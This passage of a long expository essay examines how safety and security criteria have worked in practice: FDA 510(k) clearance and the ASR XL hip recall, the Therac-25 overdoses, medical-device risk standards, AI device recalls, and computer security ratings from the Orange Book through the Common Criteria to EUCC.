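If each device can fail 5 per cent more often than the one before it and still pass the comparison, then after seven generations the last device can fail 41 per cent more often than the first (1.05<sup>7</sup> ≈ 1.41). Bench tests may miss clinical differences much bigger than 5 per cent. Researchers call the gradual change in technology or use along a chain of these comparisons predicate creep. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* gives changes of material, power source and site in the body as examples.

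*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited a single predicate, but the median number of ancestors was 33, spread over an average of seven generations. One mesh had 165 ancestors. In 128 cases the tracing stopped because the public record did not identify an ancestor's own predicates.

### The ancestors of a metal hip

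An artificial hip has a ball, on a stem in the thigh bone, that turns in a cup in the pelvis. In DePuy Orthopaedics' ASR XL, the ball and cup were both cobalt-chromium alloy. In 2008 DePuy applied to sell it in larger sizes. The FDA's file, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, shows that DePuy named seven predicates, or older devices for comparison, including two of its own earlier ASR cup systems, a metal hip from Wright Medical, and stems and adapter sleeves. DePuy wrote that it was "simply" adding sizes and that the device raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. It supplied no clinical data, and the FDA cleared the device on 2 July, 86 days after receiving the application.

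*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL's predicates back through more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 different cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. The ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball were each similar to something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three, as RAPS explains in its account of the article, *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013). Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". Allowing split predicates is a serious flaw in the method, because two features that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

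DePuy's hip met the criterion through a chain of comparisons that ended in three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients who received them were much more likely to need a revision, a further operation to replace the implant.

The ASR XL failed too. In September 2008, two months after the clearance, Australia's national joint registry reported a high rate of revisions. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported a revision rate of about 13 per cent within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in August 2010.

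Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, so Congress had meant them to need premarket approval. But the 1976 law let Class III devices of existing types use 510(k) until the FDA issued a regulation for each type. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing this work, yet 19 types were still using 510(k) in December 2012. The FDA finally required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips in February 2016, almost 40 years after the Amendments. The FDA also had little freedom to reject a bad predicate, even one its maker had voluntarily recalled. In 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, said the law obliged the agency to accept any eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market.

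Ardaugh and colleagues thought a clinical trial might have revealed the problem. A trial with 200 patients in each group probably would have, since those revision rates imply about 26 revisions in one group and six in the other, but it would have needed five years of follow-up. The registries revealed it sooner because they recorded nearly every operation in a country. The Australian data showed the difference within nine months of surgery, but by then surgeons had already implanted the hips.

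### Recalls and the problem of base rates

One notorious hip implant can't show that the whole system works badly, so researchers have studied recalls. The FDA grades recalls in the opposite order from devices, with Class I the most serious.

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA judged could cause death or serious harm to health. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71 per cent) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19 per cent) had premarket approval and eight (7 per cent) were exempt from review. They concluded that the regulatory process needed reform.

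Industry replied by citing the recall rate per device. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told a Senate committee that more than 99.7 per cent of 510(k) applications had led to no Class I recall for a reason relevant to the review. He added that fewer than 9 per cent of Class I recalls involved clinical risks that might have gone undiscovered before sale (Hall 2011). David Nexon of AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, said it was hard to imagine another process with as good a record (Barbella 2010).

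Zuckerman's percentages do not show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, because far more devices are cleared through 510(k) than receive premarket approval. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted 28,246 devices cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017 and 310 original premarket approvals. If devices from both routes were equally likely to need a recall, about 99 per cent of recalls among reviewed devices would involve 510(k) devices. In Zuckerman's data, 80 out of 101 did, or 79 per cent.

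Dubin and colleagues followed each device until the end of 2019. Class I recalls affected 216 of the cleared devices (0.8 per cent) and 16 of the approved ones (5.2 per cent). After adjustment for time on the market, approved devices had 7.3 times the risk of a Class I recall and 2.7 times the risk of any recall.

Pacemakers need premarket approval because they are riskier than powered wheelchairs to begin with, and regulators watch them more closely after sale, so this does not mean that clinical trials make devices less safe. Dubin and colleagues also counted only original approvals but included recalls caused by later changes to those devices. Judging the 510(k) process would require knowing how the same cleared devices would have fared under stricter review, which neither study can show.

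Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) records the hip recall as Class II, the middle grade. Counts of Class I recalls, including the figures the industry cited in defence of the process, therefore omit this device, even though about one patient in eight needed surgery again.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) is less open to the base-rate objection because it compares 510(k) devices with other 510(k) devices. The researchers started with 156 such devices that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They identified predicates for 127 of these, and in 56 cases (44.1 per cent) a predicate had also had a Class I recall. Among later devices, those that relied on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as those that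 relied on matched predicates without one (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

The association is strong, but it may have causes other than faults passing from one device to the next. A company with poor quality control may use its own recalled product as the predicate for its next one, and some kinds of device may be risky whatever predicate they use. In either case, a recalled predicate is a useful warning that the equivalence test does not take into account.

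The age of a predicate is a less reliable sign of risk. In 2018 the FDA proposed publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old. But a companion study to Kadakia's, which MedTech Dive reported, found that devices with older predicates were less likely to be recalled. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 81.2 per cent more likely than average to be recalled. An old design that has stayed on the market may have proved safe in use, so pushing makers towards newer predicates could do harm.

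### A criterion that nobody could replace

The Institute of Medicine's review, published in July 2011, concluded that 510(k) could not become a test of safety and effectiveness as long as it only compared new devices with old ones. It advised against spending more on the process and recommended a new framework that would cover devices both before and after sale. The committee found the available data too poor to judge how safe cleared devices were. It did not think that unsafe devices amounted to a public-health crisis, since long use of older devices gave some confidence in them.

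The FDA and AdvaMed both rejected the central recommendation. Shuren said the FDA believed that 510(k) "should not be eliminated" and that changes already under way matched many of the findings (California Healthline, *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*). AdvaMed objected to replacing a working programme with an "untried, unproven, and unspecified" legal structure (Health Imaging, *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*).

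AdvaMed had a point, because the committee also said there was not enough information to design a replacement for 510(k). Whether 510(k) is an example of lock-in therefore depends on the device. For metal-on-metal hips, the law had provided a better criterion, premarket approval, since 1976, but the FDA was slow to require it, so the weaker one stayed in force. For most Class II devices, nobody had worked out a better criterion that was also affordable, and the 510(k) process did little to produce the missing knowledge. Outside researchers could test the DES cipher by attacking it, but a 510(k) clearance gives them little to study because the maker need not measure how patients fare.

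Stricter premarket review also has limits. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023, and found that most features of the devices and their trials did not predict which would later have serious recalls (RAPS, *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*).

### Why testing could not clear the Therac-25

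Many device failures begin in the way a company designs and makes its products. In William Maisel's analysis for the Institute of Medicine's review, manufacturing errors caused 28.8 per cent of 510(k) recalls, device design 28.4 per cent and poor control of changes 11.9 per cent. A second approach to device safety therefore regulates the maker's work, and the case for it is clearest for software.

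The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. "An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what happened.

The machine could treat a tumour with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a metal target, using about 100 times the current of an electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. If the high-current beam came on while the target was out of the way, it hit the patient at full strength.

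In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and part of it did not register a correction made in that time, so the screen showed the right treatment while the machine prepared the wrong one. New operators typed too slowly to trigger the fault. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it only after practising entering the data quickly.

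A different error caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. Before treatment, a program repeatedly added 1 to a stored number, and the machine checked the position of the turntable only if the number was not zero. The number had eight bits, so it rolled over to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that instant, the machine skipped the check.

Suppose a tester wants 95 per cent confidence that fewer than a fraction *p* of treatments go wrong, and sees no failure in *n* trials. The number of trials has to satisfy

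(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Testing can find software errors, but it can rarely show that no dangerous ones remain. Showing that a device fails no more than once in 100,000 treatments takes 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must resemble real use, including how quickly experienced operators type, and any change to the software makes the old results less relevant.

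AECL had made much bolder assumptions. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10<sup>−11</sup> without justifying the number. AECL also reused some software from earlier machines. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault, but it had separate hardware that stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. AECL left that hardware out of the Therac-25. Reusing a component with a good record in another device proved deadly, which is the same danger as the split predicate in the metal hip.

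Leveson and Turner argued that fixing one error at a time would not make such a machine safe. They wanted makers to document and review software as they wrote it, and to build in protection that did not depend on the software. They also wanted makers to investigate every report of trouble, whereas AECL had at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

### ISO 14971: the maker sets the limit

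ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, was first published in 2000, and its current third edition dates from 2019. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. It is a process standard that sets out a fixed sequence of work for the maker, which a machine like the Therac-25 can illustrate.

The maker starts with a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. It then describes the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an operator overriding error messages. Next it lists the hazards and the situations that expose people to them. Here the hazard is the strong electron beam, and the hazardous situation is a patient lying under it while the target is out of place.

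The maker estimates each risk, often by splitting the probability in two. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the hazardous situation arises and *P*<sub>2</sub> the probability that it then leads to harm. The probability of harm is

*P* = *P*<sub>1</sub> × *P*<sub>2</sub>.

If the target is out of place in one treatment in 100,000, and half of those cases injure the patient, *P* is one in 200,000. The maker checks this probability and the severity of the injury against its criteria.

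If the risk is too high, the maker must reduce it, and the standard ranks the ways to do so. Safer design comes first, such as a machine that physically cannot produce the strong beam without the target. Protective measures come next, such as a switch that cuts the beam. Warnings and training come last. The maker must verify that each measure is in place and works, and check whether it creates new hazards. If a risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the maker may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it.

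The maker then judges all the remaining risks together, reviews the whole process before the device goes on sale, and collects information from production and use while the device is in service. If an accident shows that an estimate was wrong, the maker has to return to the analysis, as AECL would have had to do after the first overdose.

ISO 14971 sets no acceptable level of risk. Instead, the maker's top management must adopt a policy for setting the criteria, taking account of the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. Two companies can therefore follow the standard correctly and accept different risks from similar machines. This freedom is justified because a cancer patient may sensibly accept a risk from treatment that would be unacceptable from a thermometer, so no single limit would suit both. However, the company also pays to meet the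 limit it chooses, which gives it a financial reason to accept more risk.

Regulators provide a check, and they have not always been satisfied with the standard. The 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 included annexes listing seven points on which the standard did not match EU law. For example, the standard let makers disregard negligible risks and stop reducing a risk once it was as low as reasonably practicable, while the law required them to reduce every risk as far as possible.

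Researchers can't easily measure how much ISO 14971 has improved safety, because makers that sell internationally generally follow it, which leaves no good comparison group. The standard has aged better than DES because it contains no number, like DES's 56-bit key length, that faster computers or new materials could make obsolete.

### IEC 62304: assume that the software fails

IEC 62304, first published in 2006 and amended in 2015, applies this approach to software. AECL's analysis had used a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> for one software failure, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate how often a program will fail. To deal with this problem of *P*<sub>1</sub>, the maker must assume for classification that the program will fail, with a probability of 1.

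The maker then classifies the software by the harm its failure could cause, after allowing for protection outside the software. Software is in Class A if its failure cannot lead to an unacceptable risk, in Class B if it could lead to an injury that is not serious, and in Class C if it could lead to death or serious injury. These classes are unrelated to the FDA's device classes. The Therac-25's control program would have been in Class C. A separate switch that reliably stopped the beam could have justified a lower class, so the rule gives makers a reason to add the kind of hardware that AECL had removed.

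The class determines how much work the maker must do and document. Software in every class needs a development plan, written requirements, testing against those requirements, and procedures for tracking versions and resolving problems. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on individual units of the program, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit. IEC 62304 doesn't prescribe a programming language or particular methods, or set a tolerable number of errors.

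Process standards can also become fixed in law. In February 2026 the FDA replaced most of its quality rules for device makers with ISO 13485, the international quality-management standard for medical devices. The regulation refers to the 2016 edition, so if ISO revises the standard, American makers will still have to follow the old text until the FDA amends its rule. ISO and IEC have also extended the process approach to AI, with management-system standards for organisations that develop or use it.

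### Approving changes in advance

Software that learns from data fits awkwardly into a system that clears fixed products. The maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans may want to retrain it every few months, as hospitals buy new scanners or the maker obtains more images. If each significant change requires a new 510(k) application, patients may have to use an inferior version in the meantime, but without that requirement the program could gradually become different from the one the FDA reviewed.

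In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise predetermined change control plans, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices two years later. In a plan, the maker describes the specific changes it intends to make, sets out a protocol for each one, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. Each protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update.

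For the stroke program, a plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that the new version detects at least as many strokes as the old one in a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to find tumours, goes through the ordinary process.

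The law also limits predicate creep. Another company may use the device as a predicate only in the version that the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan, so changes that the FDA has not individually reviewed cannot become the baseline for the next device. This does not correct any earlier creep in the chain of predicates that led to the cleared version. The plan also depends on the quality of its tests. If a set of stored scans does not represent the patients in a particular hospital, a new version can pass every test and still do worse there.

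Few cleared AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the cleared devices.

Recalls provide some indirect evidence. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, 182 times in all, and 109 of those recalls involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. Of the recalls, 43.4 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. It is fairer to compare the share of devices recalled in each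 year after clearance. About 3.4 per cent of AI devices had a recall in their first year, while Maisel had found a rate of 1.6 to 1.9 per cent a year for 510(k) devices in their first three years. After five years, 91.8 per cent of AI devices and 92.6 per cent of the 510(k) devices in Maisel's study were still free of recalls, so the AI devices seem to have had their problems sooner rather than more often.

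Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link among 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall by August 2024. Before adjustment, 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study had a recall, compared with 2.6 per cent of those with one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped widely. There were too few recalls to show how much a clinical study helps.

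Other device features mattered more in Ren's analysis. Software combined with hardware had more than four times the recall risk of software alone. Devices with reported problems in use, including clinicians not using the software as its maker expected, had an estimated 3.3 times the recall risk of other devices, though the uncertainty ranged from about no difference to more than tenfold. Retesting an updated program on stored scans would not reveal such problems, just as AECL's tests had not revealed what happened when an experienced operator typed quickly.

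## Graded criteria for secure computers, 1983 to 2026

A spy who copies a computer file may leave no trace, so security failures are hard to count. The US Department of Defense therefore based its criteria for secure computers mainly on a theory of how secrets leak. It published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria in August 1983 and revised them in December 1985. Most people call them the Orange Book, after the colour of the cover.

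The theory grew out of an Air Force problem around 1970, when computers had begun to serve many users at once. Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the Military Airlift Command wanted staff without security clearances to share a computer that sometimes held details of classified missions. A Defense Science Board report had just concluded that existing technology could not protect the secrets from uncleared users. In 1972 another panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year. It recommended building such computers around a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to use information, protects itself from interference, and is small enough to analyse and test completely.

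Lipner saw the criteria from both the government's side and the manufacturers'. He worked on the Air Force's problem in the 1970s, reviewed the Orange Book while at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and later joined Microsoft.

### A mathematical rule for keeping secrets

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, turned the military's rules for classified papers into mathematics. In their model every file has a label, consisting of a level *l*, from Unclassified up to Top Secret, and a set *C* of subject categories, such as "nuclear". Every running program also has a label, which cannot exceed its user's clearance. One label dominates another, written (*l*<sub>1</sub>, *C*<sub>1</sub>) ≥ (*l*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>2</sub>), if

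*l*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *l*<sub>2</sub> and *C*<sub>1</sub> ⊇ *C*<sub>2</sub>,

which means that its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

The reading rule is the one that a clerk with a locked cabinet would apply. The writing rule deals with dishonest software. Suppose an officer with a Secret clearance runs a game that someone has rigged to copy files. The game has the officer's permissions, so the reading rule alone would let it copy a Secret report into an Unclassified file. But a program *P* that copies from file *A* to file *B* must obey both rules, so

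label(*B*) ≥ label(*P*) ≥ label(*A*).

Whatever the game does, the information stays at its own level or moves up. These controls are called mandatory because users can't waive them. Discretionary controls let a file's owner decide who may use it. They would not stop the game, because it can change who has access to the officer's files, just as the officer can.

The model protects only secrecy. It lets an Unclassified program write to a Secret file, so damage can spread to higher levels. In 1984 the American computer scientist Fred Cohen demonstrated a virus that spread this way on a computer that enforced the model.

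*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) showed that the model also had a logical gap. McLean imagined a system that answers any request by lowering every label to the bottom level and then granting the request. Every state of this system obeys both rules, yet it keeps no secrets. Defenders could answer that real systems did not let labels change so freely, but the two rules did not impose that restriction.

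### Seven classes

The Orange Book combined this model with simpler controls in seven ranked classes. The 1985 edition (Department of Defense, 1985) gave manufacturers a guide to what to build, with "particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data", and gave military buyers a way to assess systems and write security into their contracts. Each higher class added security features, stronger evidence that the features worked, or both. The last column of the table gives Lipner's count of completed evaluations, which includes new versions of the same products.

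| Class | What it added | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Logins, and discretionary control of files | 1 |
| C2 | A log of each person's security-related actions, and clearing of storage before another user receives it | 32 |
| B1 | Labels, and mandatory controls that use them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy, a more orderly design, and a search for hidden ways to signal between programs | 6 |
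| B3 | A full reference monitor, simple enough for thorough analysis and testing | 5 |
| A1 | The same features as B3, with a formal specification and mathematical checking of the design | 4 |

The people who wrote the criteria expected manufacturers to enter at C2 and move quickly to B1, which staff at the government's evaluation centre called "training wheels". They expected the interesting work to be at B2 and above. Schaefer, one of the writers, later defended the criteria in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* as a distillation of what many researchers considered the soundest proven principles, but acknowledged that the classes were explicitly for standalone computers.

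### Arguments over a rating

The first surprise came in 1984, when evaluators gave RACF, an IBM security product, a C1 rating, though a draft of the criteria had named it as an example of class C2. People at the time attributed the lower rating to RACF's failure to clear old data from storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the computer too much.

The published book contained no examples, so manufacturers and evaluators had to argue about its wording. They disagreed, for instance, over whether a channel that carries messages between programs was a "named object" that needed access controls. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. One entry from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

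The evaluators also demanded detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the criteria required little at those levels. Their motive was reasonable, since they could not judge a system they did not understand. But manufacturers ended up paying people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators and did not help the developers. A manufacturer could not tell from the criteria alone what rating its product would get, which is a serious defect in criteria that other people are supposed to apply consistently.

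Evaluation also took so long that the results could be out of date. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, and it received its C2 rating in December 1999, about two months before Windows 2000 went on sale.

### Few buyers for the top classes

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluations at B2 or above. IBM built a B2 version of its Xenix system for personal computers, then stopped selling it and gave it to a security consultancy. Digital spent most of the 1980s on an A1 system that would let one of its VAX computers run separate virtual machines at different security levels. It cancelled the project in 1990 because too few customers wanted it.

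The government had meanwhile tried to create demand for systems with lower ratings. In July 1987 the *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* gave federal agencies and their contractors five years to bring up to C2 any shared computers whose users had different rights to classified or sensitive information. The policy came from NTISSC, the committee that set national policy for the security of such systems, and became known as "C2 by '92". An agency could make an exception if the change was too expensive, technically unsound or disruptive, but it had to record the reasons and what it would do instead.

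The rule increased the supply of rated products, though late. Evaluators completed 30 evaluations from 1984 to 1992 and 46 over the next six years, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Lipner says most manufacturers put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation, so a government buyer could hardly avoid getting a rated one. Logins, file permissions and security logs are now ordinary features, though Lipner leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

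Mandatory controls did not spread in the same way. Commercial customers had little use for military labels, and the controls made some military work harder too. In a Navy experiment with secure e-mail, a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model was almost unusable. An officer who had opened a Secret message, for example, could not use the same program to send an Unclassified reply, because the model forbids writing to a lower classification level. Designers had to exempt certain "trusted" programs, and each exemption weakened the model's mathematical guarantee.

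Roger Schell, who had led much of the Air Force's research and was the evaluation centre's first deputy director, continued to defend the Orange Book. In a 2001 paper, "Information Security: Science, Pseudoscience, and Flying Pigs", he argued that the science for building verifiably secure systems already existed, but that the profession lacked the discipline and will to use it. Lipner concluded nearly the opposite, that the Orange Book had led researchers and manufacturers into dead ends and that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

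Schell had a good case for the Air Force's original problem, keeping secrets on a shared machine, because a small mechanism that people can analyse completely gives better evidence than tests of a large one. Most buyers, however, worried about viruses, lost data and strangers on the network, and their personal computers often had only one user. The Morris worm, which spread by itself through several thousand computers on the internet in November 1988, did its damage without reading classified files. The evaluation centre had issued an interpretation of the criteria for networks in 1987, but the basic classes still described a single computer. Windows NT's first C2 rating, in 1995, applied only to a machine with no network connection.

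### Separating the claims from the checking

The American evaluators accepted only American manufacturers, so other countries set up their own schemes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combined theirs in the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which they published in 1990 and revised in 1991. Under ITSEC, the sponsor of an evaluation, usually the manufacturer, stated what the product was supposed to protect. Evaluators then gave a grade from E0 to E6 for their confidence that it did so.

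This ended the Orange Book's rigid pairing of each set of features with a fixed amount of checking. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's essay for the book's thirtieth anniversary, describes these packages as well thought out but a poor fit for other kinds of product. The maker of a firewall, which filters network traffic, could now ask for thorough checking without first adding military labels.

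Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. To avoid this, the governments involved developed the Common Criteria, which became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999 and replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC, as Microsoft's *Common Criteria Certification* describes. A group of buyers or a government agency can write a protection profile, which is a list of security requirements for a type of product. The manufacturer states its claims for a particular product in a security target, which need not follow a profile, and a laboratory checks those claims.

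An Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly the laboratory has checked a product. EAL1 involves basic tests of the product's functions. At EAL4, the evaluators study the detailed design and part of the program code, and look for vulnerabilities themselves. EAL7 requires a formally verified design. A higher level means more evidence for the same claims, so it can't make up for claims that are too weak. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* gives the example of a customer who needs a program that always paints the screen black. A program that reliably paints it red could get EAL4 and still be useless to that customer.

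### The Windows 2000 certificate

Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, was writing about a certificate that Windows 2000 received in October 2002. The certification took three years and millions of dollars, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002). In Microsoft's announcement (2002), Richard Clarke, chair of the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, called it "a great step forward". By then Windows XP had been on sale for a year and had not yet been evaluated.

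Microsoft's certificate was for EAL4, with an extra check on the company's procedures for fixing flaws. The security claims followed the National Security Agency's *Controlled Access Protection Profile*, written three years earlier, in 1999. The profile took its requirements from class C2 of the Orange Book and its policies from a 1973 Defense Department manual. It assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and said it was unsuitable for defence against determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumed that every other computer on the network was under the same management, which is never true of the internet.

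SAIC's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) repeated these assumptions and excluded e-mail services, web applications and firewall functions from the evaluation. SAIC, an American contractor, wrote the document for Microsoft and also carried out the evaluation, and validators from another company checked its work. NIAP, the US body that ran the scheme, says in its *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002) that the evaluators ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five configurations and devised further tests.

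Less than nine months later, on 16 July 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced a critical flaw in Windows 2000 and several other versions of Windows. A service that lets programs on different computers work together failed to check incoming messages properly. An attacker could take complete control of a machine, without a password, by sending the service a malformed message. The service was on by default, and the security target lists it, under the file name rpcss.dll, among the parts of Windows 2000 that the evaluation covered. On 11 August a worm called Blaster began to exploit the flaw. Within days the CERT Coordination Center, which tracks such attacks, estimated that the worm had infected hundreds of thousands of machines (eWeek, *Blaster Worm on the Move*).

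Microsoft could fairly say that it had released a patch almost four weeks before the worm, and that the service was not meant for hostile networks. The certificate's assumptions also excluded attacks from the internet. But those assumptions only partly excuse the failure, because NIAP expected in its report that users might try to bypass the controls, and an untrustworthy employee on an office network could have used the same flaw. The evaluators had examined the product and missed the flaw. At EAL4, evaluators have to show only that a product resists attackers with low skill and resources, and a search of that kind can easily miss a single error in a program as large as Windows.

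Shapiro called the profile's requirements inadequate and said that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. He was right about the requirements, but an EAL4 evaluation does examine part of the code. He also conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial Unix-based systems were no better certified. Jarvis (2004) replied in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that people often overstate what an assurance level indicates about a product's security. That is a fair defence of the Common Criteria but a poor defence of how officials and companies advertised the result.

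The certificate also applied to one exact version, Windows 2000 with its third service pack and one later fix. That version was vulnerable to the Blaster worm, and customers who installed the patch against Blaster were no longer running the version that the laboratory had tested. The certificate still remained valid until September 2012, according to sec-certs' *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*.

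The C2 requirements thus outlived the Orange Book. In 2005 Microsoft received EAL4 certificates for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003, and TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) warned that these relied on the same assumption about a single, jointly managed network. C2 persisted partly because of lock-in, since the NSA had deliberately made the new profile equivalent to it, which helped existing products carry over. Anyone could read in the profile that it did not suit hostile networks, but there was no agreed criterion for an operating system that faced the internet, so the old one had no obvious replacement.

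### Narrow tests in America, simulated attacks in Europe

From the late 1990s, independent researchers made a business of finding flaws in commercial software. Lipner says their work showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones, though he gives no figures. By 2005, some of the national agencies that ran the Common Criteria had begun to doubt that detailed examination was worth its cost. In March 2014, the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the expense.

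NIAP stopped awarding assurance levels and moved to profiles for particular types of product, which list the required features and the exact tests for them. Its operating-system profile, for example, includes a test that programs load at unpredictable places in memory, which makes flaws like the one behind Blaster harder to exploit. The tester runs the same program on two machines and compares the locations. Two laboratories should get the same result, which often did not happen under the Orange Book. However, a fixed list of tests finds only the weaknesses its writers thought of. In 2014, the countries that recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates limited recognition to EAL2 and below, except for products that follow a profile they have developed together.

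European agencies kept grading products at higher levels. Much of their work concerns chips for bank cards and passports, which an attacker may be able to study in a laboratory for a long time. In January 2024 the European Commission adopted a common scheme, EUCC, to replace the national ones, and it has applied since 27 February 2025. The national schemes had until February 2026 to finish evaluations already under way. Certification under EUCC is voluntary unless another law requires it, and manufacturers may not certify their own products.

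EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on a five-step Common Criteria scale of how capable an attacker the evaluators imitate. Steps 1 and 2 count as substantial and steps 3 to 5 as high, so the grade depends more on the strength of the simulated attack than on the amount of design paperwork.

The scheme also tries to deal with products that are patched after certification. A certificate normally lasts no more than five years, and its holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and assess their effects. The maker can have its procedure for issuing patches evaluated in advance, so that the product can stay certified after an urgent repair, much as the FDA can approve a plan for changes to a medical device. The security target still defines what the evaluators check, so a buyer cannot learn what a product protects from the word "high" on its EUCC certificate alone, just as a buyer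 in 2002 could not learn it from "EAL4".

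## Open competitions for encryption standards, 1997 to 2026

Anyone may attack a published cipher for as long as people use it, and most of the evidence that a cipher is safe is that these attacks have failed. By contrast, a laboratory that evaluates a product for a security certificate attacks it for a limited time and then writes its report.

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a message stays perfectly secret if the sender combines it with a random key that is as long as the message and never uses that key again. Delivering keys that long is impractical for most purposes, so ordinary ciphers use one short key to encrypt a lot of data. Nobody has proved that such a cipher is secure. An outright proof that no fast attack exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check.

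A typical "security proof" in cryptography shows only that anyone who could break a scheme could solve a certain mathematical problem in not much more time. If the problem is hard, so is breaking the scheme. But the evidence that the problem is hard is that people have tried to solve it and failed, and new discoveries can weaken that evidence. In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for one type of encryption, assuming that certain problems are hard for ideal lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer with rival designs, argued on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that no expert today would advocate relying on that assumption.

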